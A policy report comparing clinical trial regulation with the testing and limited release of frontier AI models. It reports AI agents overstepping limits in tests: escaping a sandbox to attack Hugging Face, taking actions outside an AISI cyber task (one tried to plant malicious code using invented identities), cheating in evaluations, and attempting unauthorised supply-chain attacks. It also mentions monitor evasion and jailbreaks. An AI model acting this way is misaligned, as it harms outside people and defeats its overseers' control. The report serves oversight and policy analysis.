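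Cluster trials complicate consent in practice because they allocate treatments to whole hospitals or GP practices instead of individuals. A patient who objects may have to go elsewhere to avoid the treatment. According to Kennedys' *A new era for UK clinical research and innovation*, the simpler consent rules began as a proposal for low-risk trials of this kind. However, the final rules kept individual consent. In the HRA's example of an imaginary diabetes trial in 80 GP practices, patients would still receive information sheets and consent forms.

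Emergency trials are the better precedent for AI because a committee's prior approval partly replaces consent. But a patient in an emergency trial might benefit from the experimental treatment, whereas Hugging Face stood to gain little from OpenAI's evaluation. A committee that approved such a test would let a company put outsiders at risk for other people's benefit. Its decision would be more like deciding whether a chemical plant may open near a town than deciding for an unconscious patient.

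### Can independent judgement carry over?

Even when nobody can consent to a test, people with no stake in the result can ask whether it is worth its risks. UK ethics committees already have to consider the general public. Before OpenAI's July evaluations, an independent committee might have asked who would be harmed if the sandbox failed and how the company would warn them. It could also have insisted on insurance, which would help compensate outsiders who never agreed to the risk but would not prevent the harm.

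An independent ethics committee can still lack technical expertise. The committee that reviewed TGN1412 struggled to get independent advice on the trial's design. A committee for frontier AI could easily face the same problem, because developers employ many of the people who know the newest models best. It would need technical advisers whom the developer did not choose or pay.

The UK arrangement, in which an outside authority appoints the ethics committee's members and the sponsor cannot start the trial without their approval, would be a better model for AI testing than an internal board. The Zurich committee belonged to the university whose researcher had proposed the study, and the university later played down the risks. An AI company's internal board would have a stronger conflict of interest, because the company's income could depend on the board's decision.

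The committee's test is the hardest part to transfer. In a medicine trial, the committee weighs the risks against the benefits to participants and to other people affected by the condition. An AI developer might point to better safeguards, faster science or a lead over foreign competitors, while the risks might fall on people who wanted none of these. Parliament or a regulator would have to decide which of these count as benefits, and whether the developer's own profit does too, before a committee could weigh such claims consistently.

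## Exposure in steps: trial phases and limited AI pilots

A trial plan also has to set out how quickly more people will take the medicine and how quickly the dose will rise. Sponsors usually raise the dose first, in a small number of people in phase 1, and then give many more people a dose that seems tolerable in the later phases. AI developers also widen access to new models in stages, but mostly by adding users, who get the full model from the start.

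### From a few volunteers to thousands

Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people, phase 2 up to a few hundred, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. A few dozen volunteers are enough to show how fast the body clears a drug and whether a dose makes most people ill. Researchers need far more patients to tell whether a drug works slightly better than an existing treatment, because chance differences between small groups would hide the effect.

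In phase 1, volunteers usually join in small cohorts, each taking a higher dose than the one before. *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of DNDI‐6148, a novel agent for leishmaniasis* describes a French trial of a drug for a parasitic disease. It had eight cohorts of eight healthy men, with six in each taking the drug and two taking a placebo. The doses were 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 220, 300 and 380 mg. The dose doubled at each of the first four steps, but the last step was an increase of only 27%. Smaller steps make sense at higher doses because harm is more likely.

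Staff can also stagger the doses within a cohort. In sentinel dosing, one volunteer takes the drug, often alongside one who takes a placebo, and the others wait, commonly for at least a day. The TGN1412 trial lacked this precaution. The wait only helps if the harm appears before it ends, so researchers base its length on how quickly they expect the drug to act and how long it stays in the body.

Trials also pause between cohorts while someone reviews the results. *Two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-escalation phase 1 studies evaluating BTH1677* reports on trials of a compound that acts on the immune system. In each cohort, three volunteers took the drug and one took a placebo. Before the dose could rise, a task force had to review the previous cohort's safety data and approve the increase. The task force consisted of the principal investigator and three people from Biothera,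 the drug's maker. Regulators typically approve the planned doses and the rules for raising them, then leave the people running the trial to apply those rules.

### The 3+3 rule

Early trials of cancer drugs usually enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers, and researchers expect some serious side effects. They want to find the highest dose that most patients can tolerate. The traditional method is the 3+3 rule. Before the trial, the researchers define a "dose-limiting toxicity", a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. They then give three patients the same dose:

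- If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one of them has one, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if all three of these escape it.
- If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the trial does not move up.

It is easy to work out how well this protects patients. Suppose each patient has a probability p of a dose-limiting toxicity. The chance that the first three all escape it is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of them has it is 3p(1 − p)², and the chance that the next three then all escape is another (1 − p)³. Together these give:

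chance of moving up = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule usually lets a fairly safe dose pass and stops a very harmful one, but it stops a dose that seriously harms three patients in ten only about half the time. The errors add up over several steps. If the five rates in the table applied to five successive doses, the trial would have a 31% chance of reaching the last one, which seriously harms half the patients who take it.

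A trial of BI 831266, a drug for advanced solid tumours, used a modified version of the rule at three Austrian sites. *A phase 1 dose escalation study of BI 831266* defines the maximum tolerated dose as the highest dose at which no more than one patient in six had a dose-limiting toxicity during the first four-week treatment cycle. Harm that appeared in the second month would not have counted towards this limit. The researchers planned to treat more patients at the chosen dose, which would give them a better chance of noticing problems that had not appeared in the first six.

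Newer designs make better use of the data. *A phase 1/2 study of DS-1594 menin inhibitor in relapsed/refractory acute leukemias* used a Bayesian optimal interval design. Before the trial, the researchers choose a target rate of toxicity and calculate two limits around it. If the target is 30%, under the standard settings they raise the dose when fewer than about 24% of patients at the current dose have had a dose-limiting toxicity, lower it when more than about 36% have, and otherwise treat more patients at the same dose.

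All these methods fix the rule before anyone sees the results. This matters because people who have spent years on a drug can usually find a reason to dismiss one bad reaction as a fluke. AI developers could adopt this practice without working out how to measure a dose of AI. For example, a company could decide in advance how many unauthorised actions would stop a model from getting access to more systems.

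### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose nobody in a trial comes to serious harm. The drug may be safe, or the trial may have been too small to reveal the danger. If the true risk to each person is r, the chance that n people all escape harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the largest risk that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small risks, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3 ÷ n. This gives the rule of three, which states that if none of n people comes to harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3 in n.

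| People treated, none of them harmed | Upper limit on the risk to each person |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The figure for six people comes from the exact equation, because the shortcut is inaccurate for very small groups and would give 50%. Six is the number who took the drug in each cohort of the leishmaniasis trial, and 48 is the total across all its doses. Even a phase 3 trial in which none of the 3,000 patients has a serious side effect can't rule out one that kills one person in 2,000. If a million people later took the drug, that side effect would kill 500 of them.

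For AI, the rule's result depends heavily on what counts as one observation. If a developer reviews 300 tasks and finds no serious misbehaviour, the risk could still be as high as 1% per task. An agent that performs 100,000 tasks a month could then misbehave seriously 1,000 times.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble later use, so a developer may not be able to lower this limit simply by running many more tests than a drug company can. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so the developer may learn little more from a thousand similar tasks than from ten. Pilot users also differ from the general public. If a company gives a model only to people it trusts and none of them misuses it, the company learns very little about what criminals would do with it.

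### The death in Rennes

In January 2016 a healthy volunteer died in a drug trial in Rennes, France, after earlier groups had taken lower doses without serious harm. The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, in the hope of treating conditions such as chronic pain and anxiety. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The trial was the first to give BIA 10-2474 to people, but *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* points out that researchers had already studied other FAAH inhibitors in people. The reviewers therefore had some reason to think that this kind of drug was safe.

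The volunteers first took single doses of up to 100 mg. Later groups took daily doses, and a group on 20 mg completed ten days. The next group took 50 mg a day. On the fifth day, one of these men fell ill with neurological symptoms and went into hospital, where he died a week later, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. The five other men on the drug got another dose the morning after he went into hospital, and several of them also became ill.

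The final dose increase was too steep. The daily dose had doubled at each earlier step, but this time it rose to two and a half times the previous dose. By the fifth day, each man had taken 250 mg in total, more than anyone before him. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* notes that a drug can build up in the body over repeated doses and may then act on more than its intended target. A sentinel volunteer who started one day ahead would not have revealed in time a reaction that took five days to appear.

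Animals had shown warning signs too. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a review of drugs of this type, reports that several animals died while researchers were looking for the highest tolerable dose. Some animals became weak and uncoordinated even at doses below those considered toxic.

European regulators revised their guidance on first-in-human trials because of this death, and the new version took effect in February 2018. The old version concentrated on choosing a safe first dose, while the new one also covers repeated doses and trials that combine several stages under a single plan. These plans save time, but reviewers have to judge the later stages before anyone has results from the earlier ones.

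The Rennes trial is relevant to AI agents that work for long periods. A model that behaves well in thousands of one-hour tasks may behave differently after a week of continuous work, when it has gathered more information and had more chances to access other systems. Developers could treat long running times as a new level of exposure and test them separately. They would also need a rule for what to do when part of a test goes wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after a security alert in June 2026, much as the staff in Rennes kept giving the drug after the first man fell ill.

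### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known limited pilot of a frontier model is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave organisations it selected access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

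The pilot was mainly meant to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explained that the model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. A phase 1 trial is instead meant to find out what a drug does to people. The nearest medical comparison might be a company that delayed a drug's launch until hospitals had stocked the antidote.

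Flaws found and fixed are therefore a better measure of the pilot's success than the partners' own safety. Anthropic reported at launch that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The company also promised to share what it learned from the pilot with the rest of the industry.

Anthropic also monitored the partners' use with automated classifiers, which looked for misuse but did not block requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, an independent guide to the system card. The first outside users therefore had a less restricted model than the public got later with Fable 5. This reverses the order used in drug trials, where the first volunteers get the smallest dose. Anthropic's order is defensible, because it trusted these organisations and they needed the model's full abilities for their work. But the pilot could not show whether the public version's filters would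 withstand people determined to get round them.

Anthropic's eventual goal, quoted by WaveSpeed, was to let users safely deploy models of this class at scale. The pilot continued after the public release of Fable 5. Mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, which describes models released in September, still lists Mythos Preview as available only to Glasswing partners. A phase 1 trial ends when its last participants have finished follow-up, and the sponsor then needs a new authorisation for the next trial. Glasswing had no comparable point at which Anthropic had to stop and seek outside permission to continue.

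### GPT-5.6 and the White House

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, in a limited preview on 26 June 2026. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

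Accounts differ on who chose the users. OpenAI described them as a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI picked them and told officials. Axios' source called the users government-approved, as did *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, which adds that these organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. This matters because officials who can reject a user have a real say over the pilot, unlike those who only receive a list.

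OpenAI had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards before the preview, and said it would continue testing with the partners. It planned a wider release "in the coming weeks" but named no result that the models had to achieve first. The government was still working out how to evaluate new models. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier that month President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release.

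OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default. In a statement quoted by Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. This objection is reasonable against an open-ended delay but would be weaker against a pilot with a fixed length and published criteria, because the company and its customers would know what had to happen before release.

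Neither pilot had the features that make exposure in a trial stepwise. The number of users could grow, but no published rule linked that growth to what earlier users had experienced. A company might well have had such a rule internally, but an outsider could not check whether the company had followed it.

### Permission to test AI in the European Union

The closest existing counterpart to a clinical trial authorisation is in the EU's AI Act. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before an AI system goes on the market, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulation. To test a "high-risk" system in this way, a developer must submit a plan for approval by the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The plan describes the test's aims and methods, where and how long it will run, who will take part and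 how the developer will monitor it.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets out the conditions, some of which resemble UK trial law closely.

| | UK trial of a medicine | EU real-world test of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The MHRA and a research ethics committee | A market surveillance authority |
| If the authority misses its deadline | The trial cannot start | The law treats the test as approved after 30 days, unless national law has no tacit approval |
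| Maximum length | Set by the approved plan | Six months, plus six more if the developer gives notice and explains why |
| Consent | Required, with exceptions such as emergencies | Required, with an exception for some law enforcement tests |
| Effects | Often irreversible | People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs |

The consent rules in *Article 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, require developers to give people clear information about a test's nature, aims and possible inconvenience before they agree to take part. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. Police may skip consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm the people involved and their data must be deleted afterwards. Developers are liable for damage under ordinary liability law, and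 authorities can inspect a test without warning. After a serious incident, the developer must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test.

Tacit approval makes this system weaker than the British one. An understaffed authority may never read the plan, and the test can still begin. The UK dropped the same rule for ordinary medicines in April 2026. The Act itself does not require an ethics committee, although any ethics review required by other laws still applies. Article 60 also does not require a developer to start with a few people and add more only if the results are good. The European Commission still has to specify in detail what the plan must contain, and could require stages.

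The requirement that outputs be reversible has no real equivalent in medicine, because nobody can take back a dose. The requirement works well for a system that ranks job applicants, since a recruiter can ignore the ranking. It would be much harder to meet with an agent that sends emails, changes software or spends money. A strict regulator might allow such an agent only to propose actions for a person to carry out, which would limit exposure much as a low first dose does.

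The scope of these rules is the main obstacle to using them for frontier AI. Article 60 covers systems for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Since July 2026 it has also covered AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It does not cover a general-purpose model merely because the model is powerful. A company would need approval to test a new model as a recruitment tool, but probably not to let its engineers use that model to write software. Project Glasswing would probably have fallen outside Article 60 too, because its partners used the model to look for flaws in software.

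These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply generally. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* makes no exception for the chapter on testing, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that July's amendments left the general date unchanged. The amendments did delay the main duties on finished high-risk systems, to December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products. A company with a new recruitment tool may therefore have little reason to ask for a test permit now, because it can sell the tool before those duties apply.

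The European Union's July amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also let member states set up their own schemes for testing AI in products covered by a separate group of laws, including those on vehicles and aircraft. The developer and the authority must agree on a test plan, so a test cannot go ahead just because the authority has not replied. These schemes do not have to require that the AI's outputs be reversible, which would be difficult for a self-driving car because it can't undo a wrong turn into traffic.

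### Sandboxes that relax the rules

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme for trying out new products, unlike the closed computing environments that developers use for tests. The UK government traces the idea to a financial technology scheme that the Financial Conduct Authority launched in 2016. Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027.

The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI that counts as a medical device. In it, manufacturers and regulators use a small number of real products to work out what evidence would show that this kind of technology is safe. Manufacturers that take part must still meet the ordinary rules before they can sell their products.

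The Regulating for Growth Bill would go further by letting ministers temporarily change or switch off laws that stop businesses from testing new products on real customers. The examples in the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) include medicines, autonomous ships and an AI Growth Lab, in which several regulators would jointly supervise tests of AI products. If a test showed that the relaxed rules were safe and effective, the government could make them permanent. The government announced the bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, which mentioned no plans for further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) promised that the powers would be ready to use the following year.

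Businesses would have to apply for a place in a sandbox and agree the test's scope and safeguards beforehand. Each sandbox would have a time limit, and the authorities could pause or stop a test if risks emerged. Most of this would be familiar to a trial sponsor, but trial law forbids an experiment until the authorities approve it, whereas a sandbox suspends some other rule that would obstruct the experiment.

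A sandbox therefore appeals only to companies that an existing rule holds back. A firm that wanted an AI system to do work legally reserved for a qualified person might apply and accept supervision in return. But UK law doesn't require permission to use a new frontier model internally or to give it to chosen partners. The developer of such a model would gain nothing from entering a sandbox and would take on conditions it can now avoid.

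## External red-teaming before release

A drug company produces most of the evidence about its own medicine. It pays for the trial, chooses clinics or hospitals with suitable facilities, and relies on a qualified investigator to run the trial at each one. The MHRA reads the results but does not give the medicine to anyone itself. Its inspectors can visit a site to compare the reported data with the original patient records.

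AI developers also test their own products, but governments do some of the testing themselves. AISI's staff give unreleased models difficult tasks, try to break their safeguards and record what happens, as if the MHRA ran its own phase 1 clinic. The British government therefore gets first-hand evidence that it would not have about a new drug. It also risks doing damage with one of its own experiments, which nearly happened in July 2026.

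### What AISI gets to test

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, two years after it opened. The annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), repeats that figure for the year to March 2026, so it is better read as a minimum than as a current count. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its employees as recruits from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies.

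No law requires AISI to test every frontier model. AISI said in 2024 that it had concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models then available.

AISI gets much more access than a customer does. For some tests of dangerous abilities, it switches off the developers' filters. It also tests the safeguards themselves, to learn how much effort an attacker would need to defeat them. AISI's *Blog* describes tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and, in July 2026, attempts to get past the monitors that AI companies run internally. The monitor tests are directly relevant to internal deployment, where a monitor may be one of the few safeguards in place.

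All of this depends on the developers' agreement. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). No law entitles AISI to a model, so none sets how early it must receive one or how long it can test it.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". By Kelly's count, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic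 had declined to submit a model to AISI.

The Straits Times reported that the US government dropped the request in October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and warn that AISI can no longer assume it will get early access (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). A developer can still launch a model in Britain after withholding it from AISI, although a drug company could not run a trial there without giving its data to the MHRA.

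### What happens to the results

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has since published more, including evaluations of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In a written answer in March 2026, Narayan said that AISI's tests had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that there were dozens of vulnerabilities. Neither source gives details of them, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were.

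Safeguards have improved on at least one measure, the time AISI's testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Developers work on their safeguards anyway, so AISI can't take all the credit. Several hours is also not long for a determined criminal, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

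AISI cannot stop a developer from releasing a model with a flaw that AISI has reported, and it has not asked for that power. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which AISI published in October 2026, states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements. AISI aims to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal technical standards.

### Testing by agreement in the United States

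The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before release and again afterwards. The companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

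Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Carvao supports this testing but thinks it becomes risky without statutory limits, clear standards, deadlines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference. UK trial law gives drug sponsors most of these safeguards, whereas CAISI's agreements rest on no comparable statute.

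President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a second route. It directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold, in consultation with other officials. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

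Fortune described the 30 days as coming before a broader release, but the two law firms read the framework as giving the government access to the model before even a limited pilot. This makes its timing closer to that of a clinical trial authorisation than a marketing authorisation. The framework does not delay internal deployment, and it might not cover a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but modest hacking skills.

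It also lacks the force of a trial authorisation. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government can expect thirty days at most, and a developer could offer less, whereas a trial sponsor has to wait for the MHRA's decision. The White House can still pressure a company, as it did over GPT-5.6.

### An AISI test that reached real people

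In July 2026, agents taking part in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the behaviour began on 25 July and that its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July. Staff stopped the test within about an hour of the alert.

The agents had been asked to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 actions outside the task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented it.

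Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. On these figures, Mythos 5 crossed the boundary in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The 21% should not be treated as a general rate of misbehaviour. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents sometimes crossed the boundary even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

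The agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier that month had broken out of a sandbox, whereas AISI had given these agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

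AISI already had reasons for caution. In April, an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. On 21 July, a week before the alert, AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Private testers have had similar trouble. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test by the security firm Irregular. eWeek, citing the Associated Press, attributes the incident to a misconfiguration.

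A tester cannot easily remove this kind of risk without losing information. If AISI cuts an agent off from the internet, the test is safer but less like a real attack, and the agent may appear less capable than it is. If AISI leaves the connection open, the test itself creates a risk. Drug researchers face this dilemma less often because they can test on animals first. A compromise for AI is to allow only the connections that a task needs, as AISI already did in all its other evaluations.

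Responsibility was also less clear than in a clinical trial, which always has a sponsor. In AISI's test, Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, while AISI had written the task and opened the connection. AISI stopped the work, informed the affected parties and published an account, much as a responsible sponsor would. A rule for AI testing could make one organisation answerable for each test before it starts, so that these steps do not depend on the tester's good conduct.

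### Exempting, accrediting or approving testers

If Parliament required permission before anyone used a new frontier model, it would have to decide how to treat outside testers. UK trial law does not exempt academic researchers, and AISI's experience also counts against a blanket exemption for testers, even though exempting them would be simplest and they look for dangers on everyone else's behalf. AISI is a well-funded public body with no product to sell, and its test still reached people who had nothing to do with it.

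A regulator could instead accredit laboratories. After the TGN1412 trial, the MHRA set up a voluntary accreditation scheme for units that run phase 1 trials. Its inspectors check whether a unit exceeds the ordinary standard, particularly in staff training, facilities and readiness for medical emergencies. Accreditation isn't required to run phase 1 trials, and it doesn't replace the authorisation needed for each trial. Sponsors and volunteers can expect that staff at an accredited unit will probably know what to do in an emergency.

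An AI equivalent might examine how a laboratory isolates models, monitors agents while they work and shuts down tests. AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations, then introduced real-time monitoring and stricter controls on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for private testing firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that meet them. Their proposal concerns government contracts, but the same certificate could also be used in granting permission to test.

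Someone would also have to inspect AISI. AISI plans to have METR independently review the July incident, but was still agreeing the scope when it published its report. A standing scheme would set the scope of such reviews in advance.

Accreditation does not ensure that a test is well designed. In the TGN1412 trial, the contractor at Northwick Park followed the approved plan, and a better-equipped unit would have given the same dose. An accredited AI laboratory could likewise run a badly designed test competently. Accreditation also does not show that a laboratory's arrangements will be adequate for next year's models. AISI's mistake was to keep using an arrangement that had been acceptable for weaker models.

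Case-by-case approval addresses this because a reviewer looks at the particular model and test. For the July test, the reviewer could have asked why AISI needed open internet access when its other evaluations managed with restrictions. But approval is slow and would be excessive for most testing, much of which consists of asking a model questions. It would make sense to match the treatment to what the model could reach:

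| Kind of test | Who could be affected if it goes wrong | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A model answers questions and has no tools | Mainly the testers who read the answers | Exempt |
| An agent works on a closed, simulated network | The tester, and outsiders if the sandbox fails | Accredited laboratories only |
| An agent has open internet access and weakened safeguards | Anyone online | Accredited laboratories, with approval of each test plan |

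The boundary between the last two rows can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed network. An accreditation standard would have to assume that sandboxes sometimes fail, and require monitoring that works when they do.

### Would approval delay the discovery of dangers?

The main objection to requiring approval for tests is that dangers stay hidden while testers wait for it. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, who warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted reviews that took "a few days or a few weeks". Both were discussing checks before release, and a check before testing would add to the wait.

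Outside testers have little time to test a model before release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it. If outside testers had needed to wait thirty days for approval, they would have had less than two weeks left for testing. They might have skipped the difficult tests or reported too late for Anthropic to act on the results.

The harm done by making external testers wait for approval depends on whether the developer's staff can use the model in the meantime. If they can, the rule is perverse, because it holds back the people best placed to find the model's faults while the model is already in use. If internal use has to wait as well, the company loses time and money, but fewer people are exposed to an untested model. Requiring approval for external testing is therefore hard to justify unless internal deployment faces a rule at least as strict.

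Accidents cause delays too. AISI could not resume most of its evaluations until the start of October, about nine weeks after the alert in July. One review would have taken less time, but a fair comparison has to include the time spent reviewing all the tests that would have gone well. A reviewer also might not have objected, because AISI says its choices were common practice in the field.

Much of the wait for approval could happen before the model exists. The MHRA can't approve a drug trial's plan without knowing the substance, because the plan depends on it. An AI tester, however, often puts successive models through the same tasks in the same environment. A regulator could approve that set-up once, with limits on what agents may access, and let an accredited laboratory test each new model in it without delay. The approval would need to lapse when models became much more capable, or it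 would repeat AISI's error. If tests found a worrying new ability, a reviewer might still need to decide within days whether testing should go further.

### Who pays the testers, and what they may publish

The government funds AISI (£66 million a year, according to AISI), so it is more independent than a clinic that a drug company pays to run a trial. Its weakness is that a developer that disliked its findings could stop sharing models, and AISI would have no remedy.

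There is little sign so far that this has made AISI timid. It has named the models involved in its own incident. On 28 September 2026, while the White House's request was still in force, it published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models. But outsiders cannot tell which findings AISI chose not to publish, or whether it softened any to keep a developer's cooperation.

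Private firms may come to do more of this testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British industry that checks AI systems supports 12,500 jobs, and that the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Many of its customers will be the companies whose systems it checks, and a firm that hopes for repeat business has a reason to go easy on them, as auditors and credit rating agencies do. An accreditation body could reduce this problem by requiring testers to disclose who pays them, and by protecting their right to report serious dangers to the authorities whatever their contracts say.

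Publishing red-teaming results needs more care than publishing drug trial results, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help someone hurt people, whereas the results of a failed drug trial rarely do. Testers have good reason to wait until the developer has fixed a flaw before describing it, and to keep some methods secret permanently, but not to conceal that a test took place. A duty to register tests and publish summaries, like the one for medicine trials, would let the public know which models outsiders had tested, for what and for how long, and whether the developer had fixed the flaws they found.

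## Reporting harm, changing the product and stopping

The MHRA and the ethics committee approve a trial on the evidence available before it starts, and the trial then produces better evidence. The sponsor therefore has to keep reporting to the MHRA, ask before making important changes, and stop if the MHRA orders it to. AI developers have some reporting duties in other countries, but normally nobody outside the company approves a change to a model that staff are already using.

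### From the bedside to the regulator

Many of the things that go wrong for a trial participant have nothing to do with the medicine. Someone in a year-long trial may break a leg or catch flu. The rules call any such mishap an adverse event, and an adverse reaction is one that the medicine may have caused. The MHRA wants quick reports of suspected unexpected serious adverse reactions, or SUSARs. *Clinical trials for medicines* explains the terms:

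- A reaction is suspected if there is a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused it.
- It is unexpected if its nature or severity does not match the list of known reactions in the investigator's brochure or, for a medicine already on sale, the official product information.
- It is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital, leaves a lasting disability or results in a birth defect. An event that needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes also counts. A bad headache usually does not.

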